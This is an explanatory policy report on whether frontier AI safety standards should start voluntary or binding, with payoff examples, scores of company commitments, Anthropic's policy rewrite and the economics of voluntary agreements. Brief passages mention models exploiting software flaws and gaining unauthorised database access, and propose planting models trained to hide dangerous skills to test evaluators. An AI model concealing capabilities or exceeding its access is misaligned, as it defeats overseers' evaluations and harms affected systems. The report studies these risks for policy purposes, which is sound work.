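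The comparison with telephones is questionable, because a phone company cannot train its network to refuse to help a fraudster. Ball discusses a case in which criminals use AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day. The police would have to pursue each case, while the developer might have little obligation to prevent the next one. Ball calls it unjust to leave that burden to the taxpayer, and accepts that any sound system must make developers bear at least a meaningful part of the harm to outsiders. The annual audits are supposed to ensure this. But if a certified developer were merely careless, a victim of misuse would have no claim against it, and the user who did the damage might be impossible to find or unable to pay. ARI therefore rejects safe harbours altogether and wants victims to keep their rights under state law even when a developer has complied with federal rules.

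Participation would also depend heavily on how much developers fear lawsuits. A company that expects to win most cases, or to settle them cheaply, gains little from a safe harbour and might not join. The commission could also find it hard to act on a threat to revoke a certifier's licence. If most large developers had chosen the same certifier, revocation would strip all of them of protection because of one company's failure.

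Ball's plan never makes certification compulsory, so it isn't voluntary-first in the way Hassabis's is. It also needs a law to start, because only a legislature can create the commission and limit victims' right to sue.

### Why companies might want a rule that neither will follow alone

Competition is the best-known reason for binding rules. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and other industry leaders called for AI development to slow down. Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading developers could in theory slow their own work at any time. But they were competing with one another and with foreign companies, and Anthropic was heading for a potentially record-breaking stock market listing. The leaders' proposals therefore depended on collaboration and, to some extent, on government regulation.

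Wildeford describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. An example with invented figures shows how it works. Two developers, A and B, are about to release competing models. Each can take costly precautions or skip them, under these conditions:

- The market is worth $100 million in profit. The developers split it equally if they make the same choice. If only one skips the precautions, it releases first and takes $70 million, leaving $30 million for the other.
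- Precautions cost a developer $10 million.
- Each developer that skips them raises the risk of an accident that would drive customers away from both companies. The expected loss is $15 million for A and $15 million for B.

If A and B both take precautions, each earns 50 − 10 = $40 million. If only A skips them, A earns 70 − 15 = $55 million and B earns 30 − 10 − 15 = $5 million. If both skip them, each earns 50 − 15 − 15 = $20 million.

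| Profit in $ million | B takes precautions | B skips them |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes precautions** | A 40, B 40 | A 5, B 55 |
| **A skips them** | A 55, B 5 | A 20, B 20 |

Company A earns $15 million more by skipping the precautions, whatever Company B does. A earns $55 million instead of $40 million if B takes them, and $20 million instead of $5 million if B doesn't. B faces the same choice, so both skip the precautions and earn $20 million each, when they could have earned $40 million each by taking them. Either company could therefore sincerely ask for a law requiring precautions and still refuse to take them alone.

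Now suppose the law imposes a $20 million penalty for skipping precautions, and the regulator always finds out. If B takes precautions, A earns $35 million by skipping them and $40 million by taking them. If B skips them, A earns nothing by skipping them too and $5 million by taking them. A does better by taking precautions in both cases, and so does B. Both companies therefore take them, neither pays the penalty, and each earns twice as much as before.

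The penalty has to be large enough, and the chance of detection high enough, to outweigh the $15 million gain. If the regulator caught half of all violations, a $20 million penalty would cost a violator $10 million on average, and both developers would skip precautions again. The penalty would have to exceed $30 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would not change either developer's decision in this example unless the attorney general could prove more than fifteen violations.

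The example covers a single release, but real developers compete again with each new model, which gives a voluntary pledge a better chance. Suppose each company takes precautions for as long as the other does, and stops for good if the other skips them. Skipping them once gains a company $15 million now but costs it $20 million in every later round, because its profits fall from $40 million to $20 million. Let *w* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a company gives to each round relative to the one before. The later losses are worth 20*w*/(1 − *w*) million dollars, and the pledge holds if this is at least $15 million, which means *w* must be about 0.43 or more.

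A company that expects to compete for many years should care enough about future dealings with its rival to keep a safety pledge, provided it can see what the rival is doing. Skipped safety tests are hard to see from outside, so a pledge needs some form of inspection even when both companies want to keep it. A company that thinks the next model will decide the race gives those future dealings little weight. Schuett and colleagues warn that developers who believe the winner takes all may be willing to sacrifice safety to win.

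### Other reasons to bind developers now

The example has so far included only the two companies. Suppose that each developer that skips precautions also causes expected harm of $60 million to outsiders, who have no say in the decision. If both skip them, outsiders lose $120 million. This problem would remain even if the companies trusted each other completely. Suppose customers were more forgiving, so that each careless release cost each company only $3 million. Each company would then earn $44 million if both skipped precautions and $40 million if both took them. They would have no reason to make a pledge or ask for a law, but outsiders would still lose $120 million.

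Economists call such harm a negative externality. Lawsuits can only partly correct it, because a developer might be unable to pay for the largest accidents. Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* stresses the need to ensure that labs make decisions in the public interest.

Existing law already punishes some of this harm. After a political consultant used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) relied on a 1991 law about automated calls. According to Wildeford, it fined the consultant $6 million and the company that carried the calls $1 million. But those penalties came after the calls and fell on the people who made and carried them. If a harm can't be reversed, the law has to influence the developer before release.

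Another argument for binding rules is that a company can rewrite its own promises. ARI claims that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its safety commitments within two years. The next section examines that record. Some changes may be justified, since a company can learn that a threshold was badly chosen. Wildeford thinks fear of public anger and government action gives companies a reason to keep their word. That depends on the public noticing when they don't. Legislators can weaken a law too, but they have to do it openly, which gives opponents a chance to object.

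Voluntary standards also leave out companies that never adopt them. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the September accord, for example, and neither did any Chinese developer. This gap soon widens. Only a handful of companies work at the frontier at any one time, so a pledge that covers them covers the most dangerous models. But Ball estimates that a capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, so companies outside the pledge can soon afford to build what only its signatories could before. A law can apply to any company that reaches its threshold, including one that did not exist when the law passed.

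The last argument is about legitimacy. Tests can help estimate how likely a model is to cause a disaster, but they cannot determine how much risk people should have to accept for the benefits. Schuett and colleagues hold that democratic governments ought to have a say in how companies develop and deploy systems that could transform society. ARI goes further and would give government the final authority to set and enforce standards. Ball agrees that conflicts between social interests are political, but concludes that legislatures should settle them directly instead of handing them to a supposedly technical agency. This argument is therefore stronger for legislation than for any particular regulator.

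### Binding principles first, detailed rules later

A middle position would bind developers now but leave most technical details open. Schuett and colleagues distinguish between rules, which prescribe or forbid specific behaviour, and principles, which set a goal and let companies decide how to meet it. Most regulatory systems combine the two.

| | Rule | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Example from driving | Do not exceed 70 miles per hour | Drive at a reasonable speed |
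| Example from frontier AI | Evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities before release | Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure |
| Who works out what compliance requires | Policymakers, in advance | The company, subject to the regulator's judgement |
| Main advantages | Gives companies certainty and is easier to enforce | Adapts to new technology and uncertain risks |
| Main drawbacks | Can date quickly and encourage box-ticking | Gives less certainty and costs more to enforce |

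They recommend that governments begin by making high-level principles compulsory, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. A developer might comply by writing and following a good safety framework. Regulators would supervise developers closely, with powers to demand information and correct inadequate practices. They might require a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough) before each release. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices, and independent third parties would test models and check the companies' main safety claims. Meanwhile, governments would urgently hire and train enough experts to do all this. As good practice became clearer, more of the principles would turn into detailed rules.

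The right level of detail varies by subject. Schuett and colleagues think governments can already specify what information developers must report about their models. But they would keep requirements about dangerous training data abstract for now, because researchers don't fully understand which data create which risks. They also warn against too much detail in voluntary standards, because a bad test can do damage if every company adopts it, even when no law requires it.

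The recommendation depends on seven assumptions:

- Frontier risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are nevertheless better at judging companies' practices than at writing detailed rules.
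- Frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

The fifth and sixth assumptions are in tension. If regulators know too little to tell a convincing safety case from a weak one, a duty to be "safe and secure" leaves the decision with the developer, much as a voluntary standard does. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the fourth assumption could support either principles or rules. A company with bad incentives might interpret a principle too loosely, but it might also follow a detailed rule to the letter and defeat its purpose. Schuett and colleagues would favour more rules if adequate safety measures already existed, if researchers outside the companies could develop them equally well, or if legal certainty were a priority. American nuclear regulation started with specific rules and later became more principle-based, the reverse of the order they propose.

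California's SB 53 is a milder version of the middle position, since it requires developers to disclose information and follow certain processes but doesn't require a particular level of safety. *Trust but Verify* defends this approach as a way out of the evidence dilemma. Companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, government bodies check their claims, and legislators learn what a later law should contain. The report calls SB 53 a first step and argues that more should follow.

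Schuett and colleagues recommend much stronger rules than disclosure alone. Under their approach, a regulator could order a developer to improve a lenient framework even if it satisfied SB 53. ARI similarly argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* proposes relying on the duty of care, the old legal principle that a provider must anticipate and reduce the harm its product may cause. The government would oversee safety standards without dictating how companies meet them.

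### Where the two sides disagree

The proposals differ less than they seem to. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a plan for regulation in the summer of 2026. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also wanted a single US-led body that could set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. None of them wanted strict rules for the whole AI industry. ARI wants outside testing too, and accepts that the labs' expertise should inform the standards. Few people in this debate defend letting companies simply assess themselves or having Congress write the technical tests.

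The remaining disagreements are about when duties should become binding, what they should require, and who should decide whether a developer has met them.

| Proposal | What binds developers from the start | Who decides whether safety is adequate | What could come later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Nothing | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Models must pass its tests before US release |
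| Ball's private governance | Nothing, unless they opt in | Competing private bodies with government licences | No planned switch to compulsory certification |
| California's SB 53 | Publishing a framework and following it | Mainly the developer | Stronger laws, based on the evidence it produces |
| Schuett and colleagues | High-level safety principles | A regulator, with help from third parties | More detailed rules |
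| ARI's minimum conditions | Government standards and evaluation before release | Government | Approved private assurers take over some of the checking |

The disagreement about timing is over whether it would be worse to legislate too early or too late. A premature law could waste money, delay useful products and prove hard to repeal, while a late one could leave people unprotected as companies release models that cause irreversible harm. Supporters of a voluntary phase have to assume that good tests will arrive before the most dangerous models, and that legislators will then act on them. Supporters of immediate rules have to assume that government can enforce a duty before anyone has settled its details.

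Disagreement about what to require is easier to resolve, because different requirements can become binding at different times. A government could require incident reports immediately, introduce a general duty to control severe risks when it had enough staff to enforce it, and wait for better evidence before setting a pass mark for any test. Someone who opposes a compulsory biosecurity test today might still support compulsory disclosure of the tests that companies already run.

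Who should decide is a harder question. Amodei and Hassabis, who both lead labs, agree on testing, but Amodei prefers a federal agency and Hassabis prefers an industry-funded body. ARI would accept private assurers only if the government approved them and could step in when they failed. Better tests would not settle the question, because someone would still have to decide what result is good enough and have the power to stop a company that disagreed.

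## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

AI companies have kept many of their voluntary commitments, especially those that took little effort or suited their business. They have done worse on promises to let outsiders look for faults. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their most demanding promise, to stop if a model became too dangerous. Most of the evidence comes from what companies chose to publish, so it shows more about their promises and paperwork than about their private behavior.

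### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their original wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, becomes three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

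A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed any disagreements. The two researchers agreed on 76% of the scores, compared with about 50% expected from random guessing, so evidently many of the promises were hard to interpret.

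The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Anthropic second with 80%, while Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership may not explain the difference, because the members include the developers of the best-known models, who have more testing to report and face more questions about it.

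The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and none met all three indicators. The companies averaged 34% on encouraging outsiders to report vulnerabilities. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with governments.

These scores measure public disclosure, so a company that complied without publishing anything about it scored zero. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. Companies also have a good reason not to publish how they protect their model weights, since the details could help a thief. The zeros for security are therefore weak evidence of how secure the weights are. Some of the companies also hardly develop models.

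Silence about vulnerability reports is stronger evidence of a broken promise. Companies had promised to offer outsiders rewards or other incentives for finding faults, and an incentive works only if people know about it. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment, which is probably the study's clearest sign of unkept promises.

The method could also overstate how well companies kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The average score for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or images automatically passed. Among the eight companies that did make them, the average was 84%.

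### The Seoul frameworks

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is much easier to check. Twelve of the twenty signatories eventually published one. Ten of them were among the original sixteen, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, joined later.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise counted eight signatories that had not kept the commitment, including all three Chinese ones.

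The deadline seems to have prompted some companies to act. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the twelve frameworks in 2025. But publishing a framework did not always fulfil the whole promise. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), the watchdog group concluded that most of the original sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, had fallen short in some respect. xAI's first framework was only a draft.

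*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared all twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 weighted criteria for how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the frameworks are weak partly because companies have not adopted methods that others already use.

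None of the companies had promised to meet aviation standards, so a low score does not mean that a company broke a commitment. But under the Seoul pledge, companies agreed to define intolerable risks and stay below them, and every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept in terms that an outsider could verify. If a company calls "severe" risks unacceptable without defining "severe", nobody outside the company can tell whether it has stayed within its limit.

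### The 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a wider range of conduct. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance.

| Company | Overall grade | Signed at Seoul? | Published a safety framework? |
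|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D− | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | No | No |
| xAI | F | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F | Yes | No |

The grades reflect how safe the experts considered each company's practices, and promise-keeping is only a small part of that. One indicator, for example, is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which none of them had promised to do. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute could not verify what companies told it. Anthropic and Meta said they had put most of their frameworks into practice. The index lists implementation as still in progress at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, two years after the Seoul summit.

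For voluntary standards, the most relevant finding by the institute's reviewers is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development unilaterally. In December 2025, METR had still listed all four among the companies whose frameworks set conditions for halting development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

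### How the frameworks changed

Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's framework and two of Google DeepMind's, and found that neither company had clearly justified the changes that weakened its framework.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Would have outside teams test its safeguards | "May" give vetted outside teams unredacted versions of its publications |
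| xAI | Would notify law enforcement immediately | "May" notify law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | Gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerous acceleration | Refers only to substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Named three internal councils that would review decisions | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind | Did not mention competitors when explaining how it would judge risk | Can justify a release by how little risk it adds compared with competitors |

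Not every revision weakened Google DeepMind's framework. The Future of Life Institute credited the company with extending it to cover manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company can simplify its public document while improving what it does internally.

The change about competitors matters most, because other companies have similar clauses. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a rival's equally dangerous model could keep Meta's below the threshold. One of the institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI's updated framework also lets the company adjust its requirements according to what competitors do. The Frontier Model Forum defends such flexibility by arguing that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals release models with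 weaker safeguards.

These clauses can let the total risk rise even if every company follows its own rules. In a hypothetical example, existing models create a 1% annual risk of catastrophe, and a company may release a model if it adds no more than half a percentage point. The first release raises the risk to 1.5%. The next company uses 1.5% as its baseline and raises the risk to 2%. After six such releases, the risk is 4%.

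### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first framework of this kind. Anthropic called it a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not put those safeguards in place.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always contained an exception, which Williams and Freund show widening over time in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the risk and press the US government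 to regulate.

A smaller change followed in May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. The security part of that standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic widened the exclusion to cover sophisticated insiders generally and any insider compromised by a state, so it had to protect its model weights against fewer kinds of thief. It called this a minor revision.

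The full rewrite took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protection against theft by the most capable states is now only a recommendation. The new policy also drops the implied promise to pause, although Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to do so. The old policy planned strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if its rivals did not match them, while the new one starts with weaker safeguards that Anthropic will strengthen if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

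Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Its tests had also proved less conclusive than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic added that no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, and that the federal government had been slow to act.

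The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some no longer gave labs' safety promises any weight. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, were also critical at first but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguards already in use. But they worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. And if acting alone puts any company at too great a disadvantage, they argued, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

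In place of the commitments it dropped, Anthropic promised to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' overall risk. It does not treat the goals as binding, and it judges its own progress toward them. The February policy required outside review of the reports only in narrow circumstances. In April, Anthropic allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, to request a review and approve the reviewers.

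The timing supports some of the criticism. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that this was becoming hard to establish with confidence. Two weeks later, the new policy removed both the threshold and the requirement.

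Anthropic says it changed its promises before the conditions that would have triggered them arose, which is different from releasing a model it had promised to hold back. But a promise about future dangers protects nobody if the company can withdraw it as those dangers approach. Anthropic's difficulty with its tests is also a problem for any plan, voluntary or mandatory, that imposes stricter duties only after a clear test result.

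### Costly commitments that companies kept

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are the strongest evidence that a voluntary commitment can influence a company, because keeping the commitment was expensive. To meet its own standard, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It applied the safeguards as a precaution, without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold that required them. Anthropic says its policy led it to do this work, and Williams and Freund note how much effort it took. But Anthropic described the cost as reasonable, so the example does not show what the company would do if a safeguard threatened its business.

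Companies also kept some smaller promises. Anthropic had promised a sabotage risk report for each new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. In 2024 it disclosed several breaches of its own policy. For example, it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It considered the effect on safety minimal. It responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six, which it said would avoid rushed work.

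Anthropic made a larger sacrifice when it refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. It was defending its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, which are separate from its commitments on catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute also says that a developer may have little control over its model after a sale. When asked about a military strike that had reportedly killed about 120 children, Dario Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system. He maintained that the use did not violate the company's limits, because a human had made the final decision.

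Anthropic also held back its Mythos model in 2026 because the model could find and exploit software flaws, although the company had already removed references to cyber operations from its scaling policy. A company can therefore show restraint that its framework does not require, which makes it harder to credit the framework when a company keeps a commitment.

### What the commitments changed

To measure the effect of a pledge, researchers would need to know what each company was doing before it signed and what similar companies did without signing. Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, after they had signed, so their results cannot show whether the companies changed their behaviour. All sixteen companies published information about their models' capabilities, for instance, but they would have wanted to do that anyway to attract customers.

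Companies also choose whether to sign, and signing requires the least change from those that already have good practices. Anthropic published its framework eight months before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul pledge cannot have caused it. The strongest evidence that the pledge had an effect comes from the companies that published their first frameworks around its February 2025 deadline. But a company that expected the EU's AI Act to require a framework might have written one at about the same time anyway.

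Comparing signatories with companies that did not sign is not much help either. In the Future of Life Institute's index, five of the seven Seoul signatories have a framework, and the two non-signatories, Alibaba and DeepSeek, do not. But both non-signatories are Chinese, and none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by late 2025, so a company's home country might explain the difference just as well as whether it signed.

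The commitments may have had more influence on other companies and on legislation. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies later built comparable defences against biological misuse. It also says that these voluntary standards helped inform the laws in California, New York and the EU. Those laws require companies to publish documents much like the ones Anthropic and its rivals had already written. This is evidence that a voluntary practice can become mandatory, although legislators made publication compulsory more readily than the promise to stop.

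Future pledges could be easier to assess. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment specify what evidence would show that a company had met it, and that companies report after six months on what they have done. Those reports should distinguish new measures from ones the company would have taken anyway. The September 2026 accord is too recent to score, but its signatories could publish a record of their current practices before the auditors start work.

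## Why is the order of the two steps a problem?

Companies keep releasing models during a voluntary trial, so governments face the evidence dilemma described earlier. They may lock in a poor test if they legislate early, but waiting may leave people exposed to severe risks. The order also affects how companies behave during the trial, because what they expect from a later law changes how much they value a voluntary standard now.

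### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, a government can change it easily but doesn't know what harm to prevent. By the time the harm is obvious, businesses have invested in the technology and people depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily reverse.

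Frontier AI is somewhere between the two stages. *Trust but Verify* points out that some dangers are no longer hypothetical, since models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Legislators know much less about what would happen if AI fully automated AI research. The consequences of acting late also vary. A company can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. A single date for making every safety standard binding would therefore suit some risks badly.

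### What a company will accept to avoid a law

Economists have studied promises that companies make under threat of legislation, mostly promises to cut pollution. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) sets out a standard theory. In its simplest form, the theory predicts that a company will accept voluntary measures that cost up to *p* × *C*, where *p* is the chance that a legislature imposes a mandate if the company refuses, and *C* is the cost of that mandate to the company.

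Suppose a mandate would cost a company $200 million. If the chance of a mandate is 0.3, the company will spend up to $60 million to avoid it. If the chance falls to 0.1, it will spend at most $20 million. A $40 million testing programme therefore makes sense to the company when the chance is 0.3 but not when it is 0.1.

An earlier working paper by the same economists, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), concluded that a regulator and a single company can always find an agreement that benefits both. But the weaker the threat of mandatory rules, the less the company agrees to do, and both sides can still announce a weak agreement as a success.

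In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue that consumers have to spend time and money to organise politically, so a company can do just enough voluntarily to make a campaign not worth the trouble. They tested this using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led companies to release less toxic waste.

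### How an accord can weaken the reason to keep it

A company that has signed an accord has more reason to comply if a breach would make a law more likely. Suppose that complying requires a $40 million programme, and that a law would cost the company $200 million. If the chance of a law is zero when the company complies and 0.3 when it doesn't, complying saves it an expected $60 million, which is more than the programme costs. Now suppose that the accord persuades legislators that they have dealt with the problem, so they drop their bills and move to other subjects. If a breach would then raise the chance of a law only to 0.1, complying saves an expected $20 million, and the company gains by abandoning the programme, even though it sincerely meant to carry it out when it signed.

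Delay makes this worse. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) considers agreements that no court can enforce, so the regulator can punish a breach only by going back to the legislature. A company may then sign an agreement it never intends to keep, simply to postpone the law. Suppose a dollar paid when the law arrives is worth 80 cents to the company today. A $200 million law then costs it $160 million today, so signing and breaking the agreement saves it $40 million compared with an immediate law. If the law has only a 0.3 chance of passing after a breach, the expected cost of a breach falls to $48 million, and the company will keep a promise that costs up to that much and break a more expensive one.

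Glachant also found that lobbying has two opposite effects. If companies can get the legislature to weaken a bill, a voluntary agreement looks better by comparison, but the weaker law is also a weaker punishment for breaking the agreement.

A company can lower the chance of a law by regulating itself before anyone proposes an accord. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010) reasoned in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* that officials put less effort into legislation when a company has already solved part of the problem. Suppose the company in the example spends $20 million on its own precautions. It bears that cost even if no law passes, so the most it will accept in total is 200*p* + 20(1 − *p*) million dollars. If its early effort cuts *p* from 0.3 to 0.1, the total falls from $60 million to $38 million. If *p* falls only to 0.25, the total rises to $65 million. The early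 effort benefits the company when it brings *p* below about 0.22.

In this theory, self-regulation weakens officials' bargaining position, so it leaves the public worse off if they then negotiate an agreement. If officials can only legislate, the public is better off, because some precautions are in place even if the bill fails. Fleckinger and Glachant found that the result disappears if officials can influence how strict a law is but not whether it passes. The safety frameworks that some companies published before the Seoul summit could have weakened the later pledges in this way, but nobody has measured whether they did.

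### When success brings the law

Most of this theory concerns agreements that replace a law. Hassabis's plan promises a law if the trial succeeds, which can give a company a reason to want the trial to fail. Suppose a successful trial would raise the chance of the $200 million mandate from 0.1 to 0.5. Success would then cost the company $80 million on average. The company could make success less likely without sabotaging anything, by handing over its models late, lending the testers few staff, and disputing each awkward result.

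Segerson (1998), in *Voluntary vs. Mandatory Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control*, analysed a farm pollution policy that works the other way. The regulator sets a water-quality goal in advance and imposes mandatory controls or taxes if voluntary measures miss it. This gives farmers who want to avoid the controls a reason to make the voluntary measures work.

There is a good case that voluntary practice makes law more likely, and that companies will not mind. If a mandate required $200 million of precautions, a company that had already spent $150 million would need to spend only $50 million more, while a rival that had done nothing would have to pay the full amount, so the first company might lobby for the mandate. In their paper on a voluntary pollution programme at the US Environmental Protection Agency, Innes and Sam (2008) say that companies may join either to deter tighter rules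 or to encourage rules that raise their rivals' costs. A company may also want a mandate because it would otherwise have to match its rivals' carelessness, as in the example of the two developers above.

The state laws modelled on companies' own frameworks give this case some support, but publishing a framework takes little effort for a company that already has one. A law that could stop a release would be a heavy burden on even the best-prepared company, so voluntary practice may do little to reduce opposition to such a law.

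The *p* × *C* rule also leaves out a lot. It assumes that:

- the company can estimate both numbers and cares only about their product
- officials can see whether the company has done what it promised, which is easier with a chemical discharge than with a safety test
- the industry acts as one company.

The last assumption matters for an accord with six signatories. If all six broke it, the chance of a law might rise by 0.3, costing each company $60 million on average. If only one broke it, the chance might rise by just 0.05, costing that company $10 million on average. Each company would therefore prefer to leave the others to prevent a law by complying. Segerson and Miceli found in a working paper that such free-riding can make a voluntary agreement less likely.

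### What would show that a test works?

Hassabis's condition for making the protocol compulsory is that it prove "effective and robust". That covers several properties: separate teams should get the same result from the same model, dangerous models should fail, and safe ones should pass. A protocol could give consistent results and still pass most dangerous models.

A clean safety record would be weak evidence that releases are safe. Suppose the standards body passes 20 models during the trial and none of them causes a catastrophe. Even if each release had a 14% chance of causing one, all 20 would be safe about one time in 20. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the record would rule out only risks above about 14% per release. Ruling out a 1% risk would take about 300 safe releases, and a 1% risk of catastrophe would still be far too high.

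Planted faults would provide better evidence. Researchers could train some models to have a dangerous skill and conceal it, mix them with ordinary models, and count how many the testers caught. Near misses would also reveal gaps in the protocol, for example if a model passed the cybersecurity tests and then helped a user break into a company's network. But planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and testers learn of near misses only if somebody reports them. Someone would also have to decide beforehand what proportion of faults testers may miss, which is a judgement about risk that experiments can't settle.

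The protocol would also keep changing during the trial. If Hassabis's body updated its tests every quarter, an 18-month trial would cover six versions, and good results from the first would be weak evidence about the sixth. Tests become less useful as models approach the top score. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example from METR, where Cotra works. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a human expert 12 hours. The test had few tasks hard enough to challenge the model, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

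Harder tests take a lot of work to build. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that timing two human experts on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of expert time. That could easily cost more than $1 million, not including the cost of designing the tasks.

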